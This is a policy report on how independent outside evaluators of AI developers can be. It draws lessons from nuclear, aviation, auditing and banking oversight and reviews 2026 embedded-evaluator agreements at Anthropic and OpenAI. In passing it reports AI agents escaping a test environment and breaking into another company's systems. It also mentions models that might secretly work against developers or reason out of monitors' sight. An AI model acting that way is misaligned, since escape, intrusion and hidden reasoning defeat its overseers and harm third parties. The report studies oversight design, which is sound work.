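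Utilities take the grades seriously for two reasons. Their chief executives meet every year and learn how each other's plants have done, which is embarrassing for anyone near the bottom. A plant with poor grades also pays more to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, and an accident at that plant could cost the other owners far more. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the public's reaction to one accident could shut down the whole industry.

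The system has limits. INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for years to improve its Peach Bottom plant, but the government regulator took the decisive step in 1987, when it closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management so severely that its top executives left. American plants became much more reliable over the following decades, but they also had a stricter regulator and more experienced staff, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

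Secrecy suits INPO's job of helping its members improve, since plant managers may speak more freely if their words won't be published, but it leaves the public unable to check INPO's work. AI developers would also find INPO hard to copy because they compete for the same customers, whereas the utilities of 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and lost little by sharing their mistakes. Insurers could give an AI evaluator's findings more force by charging developers more after a bad report, though this would also give developers a stronger reason to push for a good one.

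### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into a trust to pay for an Oversight Board that would review its decisions to remove or keep posts. The company can't take the money back. Trustees formally appoint the board's members for three-year terms and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for their decisions. The board publishes its rulings, and Meta has promised to obey those on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

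These protections seem to have allowed the board some candour. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it upheld the original decision but criticised Facebook for making the suspension indefinite. It also disclosed that the company had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions. Later that year it reported that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave special treatment to prominent users.

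A trust secures a body's funding only until the money runs out. Facebook expected the first payment to support the board for about six years, but by July 2022 the company had promised another $150 million. The trustees can spend what they hold without fear, but only Meta is likely to give them more. Meta also decides the scope of the board's work. The board's policy recommendations don't bind the company, and in 2025 the board complained that Meta had announced major changes to its content rules hastily and outside its normal procedure. An AI evaluator with the same kind of trust could speak freely about whatever it was allowed to see, but it would need a separate guarantee of access.

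### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

American aviation law tries to protect individual employees instead of a separate body. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' staff to approve work on its behalf. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed these people itself, but in 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which allowed the company to select them and manage them in a special unit. FAA regulations required Boeing to give the unit's members enough authority to do this work and to prevent conflicting duties or other interference from affecting it. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did the work.

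Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control system called MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in 2019 that it had seen signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to make its own assessment.

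A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some authorised employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic, but the committee found that they had not told the FAA. Another inquiry, by advisers to the Transportation Secretary, defended the principle of delegation, and it is hard to see how the FAA could have done without 1,500 engineers.

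The formal safeguards banned interference but left Boeing in charge of its employees' jobs, pay and promotion. Congress changed part of this arrangement in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each member of the unit individually and assign members advisers from its own staff. Companies that interfere with the members' work can now face civil penalties. In 2019, the FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and it returned only part of that work in September 2025.

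Boeing also reorganised the unit. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that the new structure made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it let its own staff certify a model for a regulator. A rule against pressuring those staff would protect them much less than having somebody else decide their pay and whether they kept their jobs. Contracts with embedded evaluators raise a related problem, although these evaluators are at least employed by a different organisation.

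### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members fund it and their representatives sit on its board, so it fails the items on appointment and budget, as most trade bodies would.

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't present itself as an auditor of its members. Its report on third-party assessments describes its members' practices "rather than prescribed standards". The report lists "independence of judgment" as a mark of a good assessment but has no criterion for who appoints or pays the assessor. Developers choose the timing and depth of assessments according to what they think is most useful, and they give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". The report even allows a developer's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently separate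 from the main testing teams.

The Forum can credibly claim to know what its members do and to help them agree on methods. This is useful because the companies hold much of the knowledge about how to test advanced models. But it can't credibly vouch for a member's safety. To play even INPO's role, it would need to inspect its members, grade them and attach some consequence to a bad grade.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund is a better candidate for independence because it pays outside researchers. The four founding companies and several charitable donors announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million, mainly to develop better ways to test models. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, with advice from a committee of outside and AI company experts. The Forum has since taken over management, which removed a layer between the companies and the researchers.

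A researcher with a grant from the fund can fairly say that no single developer hired her, and others can check her methods if she publishes them. But company experts may have helped choose the winning proposals, so she can't claim to be independent of the industry. To fix this, the fund could borrow from HEI's rules by appointing the selection committee without the sponsors' approval, giving the review to different people, and publishing every result. It would also need steadier funding. Industry gives HEI about $5.3 million every year, so the fund's first $10 million equals less than two years of HEI's industry funding, even though the fund's sponsors are much richer. A voluntary fund depends on its sponsors choosing to give again, whereas a compulsory levy could provide a regular income.

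### Internal audit that reports to the board

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers who run them. Banks and listed companies have had such departments for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes them for AI developers, partly to follow the EU's code of practice. The code requires developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company is managing the most serious risks adequately.

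Under this proposal, a chief audit executive would write a plan of the risks to examine, and the board would approve it. The auditors could work at three levels:

- At the level of the model, they would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour and whether its safeguards block harmful requests.
- At the level of the surrounding systems, they would check matters such as who can reach an unreleased model, whether logs record the right events, and how staff respond to incidents.
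- At the level of governance, they would check whether safety committees and rules for approving a release work in practice, and who can override them.

An insider could add most at the last two levels. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers covers company-wide controls or checks whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Checks on governance also stay valid longer, because committees change less often than models. Leading developers have released a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would miss about two releases in three.

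A company could employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm, or put outside specialists under its own chief audit executive. Employees pose less of a security risk than outsiders but raise more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement because the company can give different people different levels of access.

Internal audit does well on the checklist only if the board is separate from management. The board should appoint the chief audit executive, set her pay and be the only body that can dismiss her. Boeing's example shows the danger of leaving those powers with managers. The profession's standards also call for an outside assessment of the department at least once every five years. These safeguards do little if the chief executive dominates the board. Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI developers, warned that genuine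 independence would be difficult in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

A well-protected department could credibly claim to be independent of the engineers and executives whose work it checks, but not of the company, because the board has a duty to the company and may want the release as much as the managers do. If the auditors find that the safety team skipped a required test, they can make sure the directors know before the model goes on sale. The directors then decide whether to tell a regulator or the public, unless the law requires disclosure or someone leaks the report.

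## What control did the embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026 give to outsiders?

Unlike Boeing with its authorised employees, a developer doesn't control an embedded evaluator's pay or promotion. But it can decide whether to let her in, what she sees, whom she meets and how much of her report the public can read. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced agreements on these points, with very different terms.

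### How the commitments arose

Evaluators had worked inside a leading developer only twice before. The first was METR's three-week trial at Anthropic in March. The second followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

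On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first step was to embed outside evaluators, which he promised Anthropic would do whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

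The voluntary accord at the White House followed later that month. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the six signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord commits them to independent evaluation. This is less than Altman had promised, because a developer can hire an independent evaluator without giving it an employee's access. When OpenAI announced its arrangements in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

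### The main terms

The table sets out the agreements as the companies and evaluators have described them.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic, at least at first | METR takes no money from developers; OpenAI supplies computing to Apollo and Transluce |
| Who chooses the people | Anthropic chose METR, which sent six employees | Anthropic chose Accenture, which is assembling a team | OpenAI chose the four organisations and in many cases can approve each team member |
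| What they can see | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Less than METR for now | Selected models, data and records for an agreed task |
| How long | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Investment planned over five years | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; METR's first phase covers one training run |
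| Whom they can interview | Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague | Anthropic's stated aim is direct contact with employees | Apollo and Transluce meet staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| Who controls publication | METR; Anthropic can redact narrow categories but has no veto | Accenture has fewer rights than METR for now | The assessors publish after OpenAI's redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
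| Other ties | Free use of models | Joint business group, joint products and staff training | Free use of models for METR; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

The agreements provide for much more work than the earlier visits did. Three people working for six days at OpenAI amount to at most 18 person-days, while Apollo's team of six, working for four months, will have roughly 500. But the time alone is weak evidence of control, because an evaluator can spend 500 person-days on a question that the developer was happy for it to ask.

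### METR's terms at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can remove only information that falls into narrow categories defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes a further protection that lets METR tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

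This last right makes the redaction rule much harder to abuse. If Anthropic cut an embarrassing passage and called it a trade secret, METR could say that the cut was unjustified and that it changed the meaning of the report. Readers would then know to distrust the published version, even without knowing what the passage contained.

Anthropic had wanted more control at first. Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a later Reuters article, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another person said the issue is so difficult because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant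 to a model's risks.

Anthropic normally withholds a model's architecture, or basic design, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. But if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down, monitoring systems that read the written reasoning would catch less, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not realise why. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les faire taire* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they matter enough. This exception is useful, but Anthropic decides when it applies.

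METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has set up three levels of access:

- At the lowest, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic allows, and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
- At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can criticise in public.
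- At the highest, it also has access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic says that newer partners start with fewer rights while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is sensible for security, because a careless evaluator could leak a weapon recipe or a company's most valuable code. But an evaluator then has to please Anthropic while it is least free to criticise the company. Anthropic will decide whether SecureBio gets broader access and publication rights after its current review. The hope of moving to a higher level therefore adds to V, the evaluator's stake in the honesty condition.

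METR faces less of this pressure because it has already reached the top level and uses its own money. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses only the financial part of this objection. METR has promised that its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, so readers will at least be able to see what it could check.

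### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture is a consulting firm with about 799,000 employees. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, Anthropic said that Faculty, an AI business that Accenture had bought, would lead a team to attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as building capacity for embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it more loosely as investment "in AI safety", so the figure is not the evaluators' fee.

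Accenture would easily survive losing the contract. Even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

The larger conflict comes from the two companies' other business together. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to sell services built on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers were to get Anthropic's coding tool. The companies also planned to pay jointly for a centre inside Accenture to design new products. Accenture now advertises a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, that it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude's safeguards were poor, their report could damage a product that Accenture's consultants were recommending to clients. The accountants'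 list of threats would class this as a self-interest threat, and Accenture's marketing of Claude adds an advocacy threat.

Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it has less reason to favour Anthropic over its main rival. But it still has an interest in persuading companies that AI models are safe to buy.

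On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions were that developers should not own or govern evaluators, that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions allow a developer to pay a fixed fee, so Accenture could meet the first and third while Anthropic paid it, but it is hard to see how it could meet the second. A dedicated business group with joint products is significant by any ordinary meaning of the word, even if the 30,000 people involved are less than 4 per cent of Accenture's workforce.

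In partial defence of the arrangement, Anthropic said that it would fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Few organisations have enough skilled people to do this work quickly, and Accenture says that Faculty has tested models for some of the leading developers. But pooled funding would not end the shared business interest, because Accenture would still sell Claude whoever paid its evaluators.

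Anthropic's October post lists independence, expertise, access and freedom to publish as four requirements for evaluators. Clubic describes this independence as having no shares in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture could arguably meet that definition, because Anthropic accounts for so little of its income, but still fail the test in the open letter. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face, which belongs to Nvidia, a supplier of chips to AI developers. The same question about independence will arise with Hugging Face unless Anthropic adopts a rule on commercial ties.

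### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each of which has a specific task. The organisations will be able to study some of the material that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had given evaluators early versions of its o3 model and reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". Under the new agreements, the organisations see more and write their own reports.

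**Apollo Research** will ask whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims support each other, so a weakness in one raises doubts about the rest. For example, finding no attempts is weak evidence if OpenAI couldn't have detected them.

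**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed in October. The two have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

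**Transluce** will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A possible second stage in 2027 would cover how the results affect decisions to release a model.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. This role is closer to extra expertise than to an outside check, and Goodfire would face a self-review threat if it later assessed a model it had helped correct. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, so OpenAI and Anthropic each have some reason to question its impartiality about the other.

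The tasks are useful, but none involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as thezvi notes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, called METR's task extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. OpenAI counters that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for testing important safety claims.

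Access to training data and unreleased models reveals far more than access to an API, and it may be enough to test a particular claim. It is less helpful for discovering a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Altman had promised access like an employee's, and an employee can usually come across such problems by accident.

OpenAI also has more control over what Apollo and Transluce publish than Anthropic has over what METR publishes. Apollo says that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Readers might then see a conclusion without the evidence and have to rely on Apollo's reputation, so Apollo's appearance of independence would matter more. Transluce's restriction may be more serious, because OpenAI could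 use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time Transluce couldn't publish what it had learned about the model.

### Who may talk to the evaluators

Employees are valuable to an evaluator because they know which logs to ask for, which tests failed the first time and which rules people ignore near a deadline. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots." She objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees.

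Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

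The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a published rumour could do a lot of damage. But an engineer might tell an Apollo assessor that the team switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can check this and publish it if it can see the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI, and the question could reveal that someone talked. If only a few people knew about the monitoring system, OpenAI might easily guess who it was.

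OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees suggests that this risk is real. All three were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside investigators. Korbak and Mikita Balesni blame the dismissals on their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI cites breaches of its rules on sensitive information.

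Whichever account is right, employees who aren't sure which conversations OpenAI permits will probably say less to an evaluator. A list of approved employees may help those on it, who know they can speak, but it gives everyone else more reason to stay silent. Balesni recalls that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why there was any negotiation at all after Altman's promise. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to meet people who aren't on the list.

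METR had asked all developers in October to allow private staff interviews. At Anthropic, employees can share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. This is a large practical difference between the two companies, though METR's first report from inside Anthropic will be better evidence than the written terms.

### Choices in the design of an embedded assessment

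Charnock and colleagues turn the design of these agreements into seven questions. The table gives the main options and what they recommend.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the developer's AI agents; security controls on those agents; alignment of models | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Through internal systems, staff and documents | Access equal to that of employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
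| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should assessments take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What should the contract cover? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | All of these, agreed in advance |
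| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in control of the text |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if the others fail to act |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend on access, duration and publication. OpenAI's agreements are closer to the flexible, short assessments they accept only as a temporary step. Charnock and colleagues would let either developer refuse a request for information if it had a specific reason and shared it with the evaluator. OpenAI can refuse Apollo information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, which are legitimate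 but broad categories.

The recommendation on serious problems addresses cases where a right to publish isn't enough. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can escape its test environment, and the next quarterly report is 10 weeks away. Publishing the details at once might help attackers, and telling only the safety manager might achieve nothing if that manager had approved the environment. A clear route to the board would let the evaluator raise the alarm without waiting for the report or making the details public. Charnock and colleagues name OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as bodies that could take this role.

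Their main argument for embedding is that it allows deeper evaluation. An evaluator on site can examine sensitive systems without copying them to another organisation, follow up a surprising result the same day and find weaknesses before they cause an incident. If something goes wrong, the evaluator already knows the systems. METR's short trial at Anthropic found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about, which is promising evidence from a single case.

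The depth of an evaluation also depends on how many people work on it. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that METR can't examine everything, but it could still do valuable work if it chose a few important questions and was clear about what it had left out. It can do this only because its agreement lets it choose what to examine.

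The paper's summary lists three difficulties: leaks of intellectual property, legal and reputational risk for the developer, and the time the work takes. The legal risk is real for OpenAI, which California sued the same week as the November announcement over incidents including the Hugging Face breach. Such a company has a reason to limit what outsiders write down, since a court might order them to hand over their notes. The summary doesn't mention the risk that evaluators become too friendly with the people around them. Some of its remedies for leaks could also make other problems worse. For example, supervising evaluators protects secrets, but an employee may not speak openly with a supervisor in the room.

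### What bank examiners show about familiarity

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, although it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the state and banks are legally required to let them in, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law obliges it to let METR stay.

Research on banks gives some support to close supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with banks of similar size that weren't among the largest in their own districts and so received less of supervisors' time. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. But the study did not measure where the examiners sat,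 so it can't show that a permanent desk inside the bank works better than frequent visits.

The evidence that examiners grow too close to banks comes more from inquiries and individual cases. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision before the financial crisis. People he interviewed described supervisors as too deferential to the banks, and one said the deference had set in within three weeks on the job. Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for her performance.

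Segarra said the pressure came from her own organisation, not the bank. If she was right, replacing individual examiners wouldn't have been enough. The same could happen at an evaluator whose managers cared more about a good relationship with a developer than the staff embedded there did.

A stronger study compares state and federal supervisors in the US, who alternate at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. The comparison is convincing because neither side chose when to examine a bank. The study found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, and more support for differences in resources and in concern for the local economy. Familiarity may therefore be only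 one of several reasons for a lenient report, but the comparison shows how much a second examiner can reveal.

For AI developers, the equivalent would be a second evaluator that periodically examined the same systems. Anthropic plans to add evaluators, which could allow this if it gave another organisation the same access as METR. OpenAI has four assessors, but they mostly have different tasks, so they will rarely check each other's findings.

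Rotation within a team is cheaper, although it loses some of the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile. Suppose a new evaluator needs two months to learn a developer's systems. She would spend a third of her time learning if she left after six months, but about 8 per cent if she stayed for two years. A team of six could replace one person every four months, so that each stayed for two years and the other five always knew the systems. METR would then need to find three new people a year for Anthropic alone, while developers are trying to hire the same people.

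## Should an evaluator be judged by its work rather than its owners?

Function criteria cover whether an evaluator's work is separate from building, advising and selling, and whether the evaluator is able to find faults. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic gives outsiders a reason to doubt the firm, but its evaluators might still find more faults in Claude than a charity with no industry ties and no security experts.

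### The Sarbanes-Oxley ban on other services

American accounting firms used to sell a wide range of services to the companies they audited. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling nine kinds of service to their audit clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, defined them in *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003). They fall into three rough groups:

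- Bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial advice and outsourced internal audit all produce work that the auditor might later have to check.
- Management and recruitment work would make the auditor part of the company's staff or involve it in choosing them.
- Investment services, legal services and expert testimony could turn the auditor into the client's advocate.

Some of the bans have exceptions. An auditor can value a client's assets if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't cover the valuation. Tax advice is legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance, but representing the client in a tax court is not. Auditors may also recommend improvements to financial controls they have examined, because the SEC treats this as part of the audit. An AI evaluator could follow the same rule by telling a developer that its monitoring misses coded messages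 and letting someone else build the replacement.

The rules also apply to individual pay. A firm loses its independence if a partner on the audit earns money for selling the client other services, even ones the firm is allowed to sell.

### Did consulting fees make auditors lenient?

Researchers can't observe an auditor's bias, so they look for its likely effects. One is a shortage of going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. If consulting fees biased auditors, troubled companies that paid their auditors more for consulting should receive fewer of these warnings. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the fees and the warnings.

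*Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Lim and Tan, 2008) reviews several other measures. Early studies linked fees for non-audit services to accounting choices that can flatter profits, but later studies found no such link. Another study found that companies that bought the main types of non-audit service from their auditors were no more likely to have to correct their published accounts. The only exception was a small class of unspecified services, which made up 4.6 per cent of total fees. However, share prices reacted less to surprising profits at companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work, which suggests that investors trusted those profits less.

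According to Lim and Tan, one interpretation is that other services damaged auditors' independence in appearance but had little or no effect on their independence in fact. They acknowledge that the measures may be too crude to detect a real effect.

Their own study covers 2000 and 2001, before the ban. In 1,692 cases of financial distress, auditors that specialised in the client's industry gave more warnings when they earned more from other services, while non-specialists did not. The specialists may have learned more from the extra work or had more reputation to lose. But specialisation made no difference to another measure, the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to change reported profits.

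In Australia, by contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were less likely to warn distressed clients. The auditors may have been lenient, or the extra work may have helped them recognise which companies would recover.

These mixed results are weak grounds for letting AI evaluators sell other services. Companies chose what to buy from their auditors, so the heaviest buyers may have been unusual in other ways. Large accounting firms also had valuable reputations to protect and faced expensive lawsuits, whereas a new AI evaluator may have little to lose. The results do suggest that banning these services has a drawback, because an evaluator can learn a lot about a developer's systems by working on them.

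### Rotation and the loss of knowledge

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work to leave an audit after five years and stay away for another five, but the firm can continue indefinitely. Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, sets out the arguments for making the whole firm leave. If an auditor expects to earn $10 a year from a client for 10 years, it has $100 to lose by upsetting the client. A five-year limit halves that amount, which lowers V in the honesty condition. A new firm may also notice problems that the old one had stopped seeing.

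The main argument against rotation is that new auditors know less about the client. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy reported in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more common during an audit firm's first three years with a client, and they found no evidence that fraud was more common in long relationships. But companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation.

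A time limit can have opposite effects on an auditor. Italy limits audit firms to nine years in three terms, and Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, expected audits to be best in the last term, when the firm can no longer hope for reappointment. But *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) argues that an individual partner who must soon leave has less reason to learn about the client.

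Governments have found it hard to decide between these arguments. In 1988 Spain introduced a nine-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same client, but dropped it in 1995, before any firm had to leave. Austria and South Korea also introduced limits and later abandoned them. The European Union has since adopted a general 10-year limit for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, though member states can extend it. Lennox found little persuasive evidence that compulsory rotation was beneficial or harmful.

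### Checking, repeating and designing tests

An evaluator also needs the capacity to find faults. How much capacity it needs depends on whether it checks the developer's test, repeats that test or designs a new one.

Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into two of 50 practice computer networks, and concludes that the model poses little danger. An evaluator could read the logs to see whether they support that conclusion. She might find that the developer had left out a run in which the model broke into nine networks. If she repeated the test on the same model, she could also learn whether the reported score was accurate. But if the practice networks were unrealistic, a repeat would give the same misleading result. She would have to design a new test, with better networks or better tools for the model, to find out how dangerous the model was.

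*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels (AL1 to AL3) based on what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What the evaluator can establish |
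|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; versions without safety training or filters | Summary of training topics; statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probability of each word in an answer | How the developer ran its tests; settings and tools of the released product | At least 20 business days | Whether targeted tests reveal hidden abilities or defeat the safeguards |
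| AL3 | The model's internal calculations | Full test reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | How far the model's abilities extend, and whether the developer's reported results are sound |

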